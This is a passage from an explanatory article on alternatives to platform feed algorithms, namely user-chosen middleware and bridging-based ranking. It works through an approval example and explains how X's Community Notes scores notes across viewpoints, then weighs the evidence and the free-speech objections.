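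Fukuyama argues mainly that this would reduce the power of a few companies over public debate without giving that power to the state. It therefore avoids many free-speech objections. The browser extension that Stray, Baker and colleagues used shows that the technology works, but they assigned algorithms to participants at random. People who can choose may prefer an algorithm that flatters their own side, and most may never choose at all. Daphne Keller, an internet law specialist at Stanford, has also pointed to a privacy problem. To rank a user's feed, an outside company may need to see posts that the user's friends shared only with their friends.

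Aviv Ovadya, who studies how technology affects democracy, has argued for bridging-based ranking, which rewards posts that win approval from people who usually disagree. Suppose 95% of left-wing users and 25% of right-wing users like one post, and 55% of each group like another. If the groups are the same size, ranking by average approval puts the first post on top, 60% to 55%. Ranking by the lower of the two groups' approval rates instead puts the second on top, 55% to 25%.

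X's Community Notes uses a related method to decide which volunteer corrections to display. Its software does not ask about party. It infers viewpoints from how people have rated earlier notes, using a model that in simplified form is

predicted rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The last term accounts for people who like a note because it suits their side. The software estimates the note's helpfulness from the approval that remains, and displays the note if the estimate is high enough. A note that only one side likes will usually get a low score, however many people on that side support it.

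The evidence for applying this to whole feeds is limited. When Stray, Baker and colleagues tested an algorithm that favoured posts likely to appeal to both parties, its effect on polarization was not statistically significant by itself. Requiring agreement also limits how many posts get a note. Community Notes displayed notes on very few of the posts that users had asked Grok to check.

Critics of bridging worry that it favours bland posts and existing opinion. Campaigns for minority rights have often begun with demands that most people disliked, and a feed that required approval from both sides might have hidden them. Such a feed could also hide an accurate report that one side refuses to believe. These are reasons for platforms to offer bridging as an option or use it as only one part of a post's score. A government that made bridging compulsory would be favouring some lawful speech over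 the rest. In the United States such a law would probably face a constitutional challenge, and in the EU it would have to comply with the right to freedom of expression in the Charter of Fundamental Rights.
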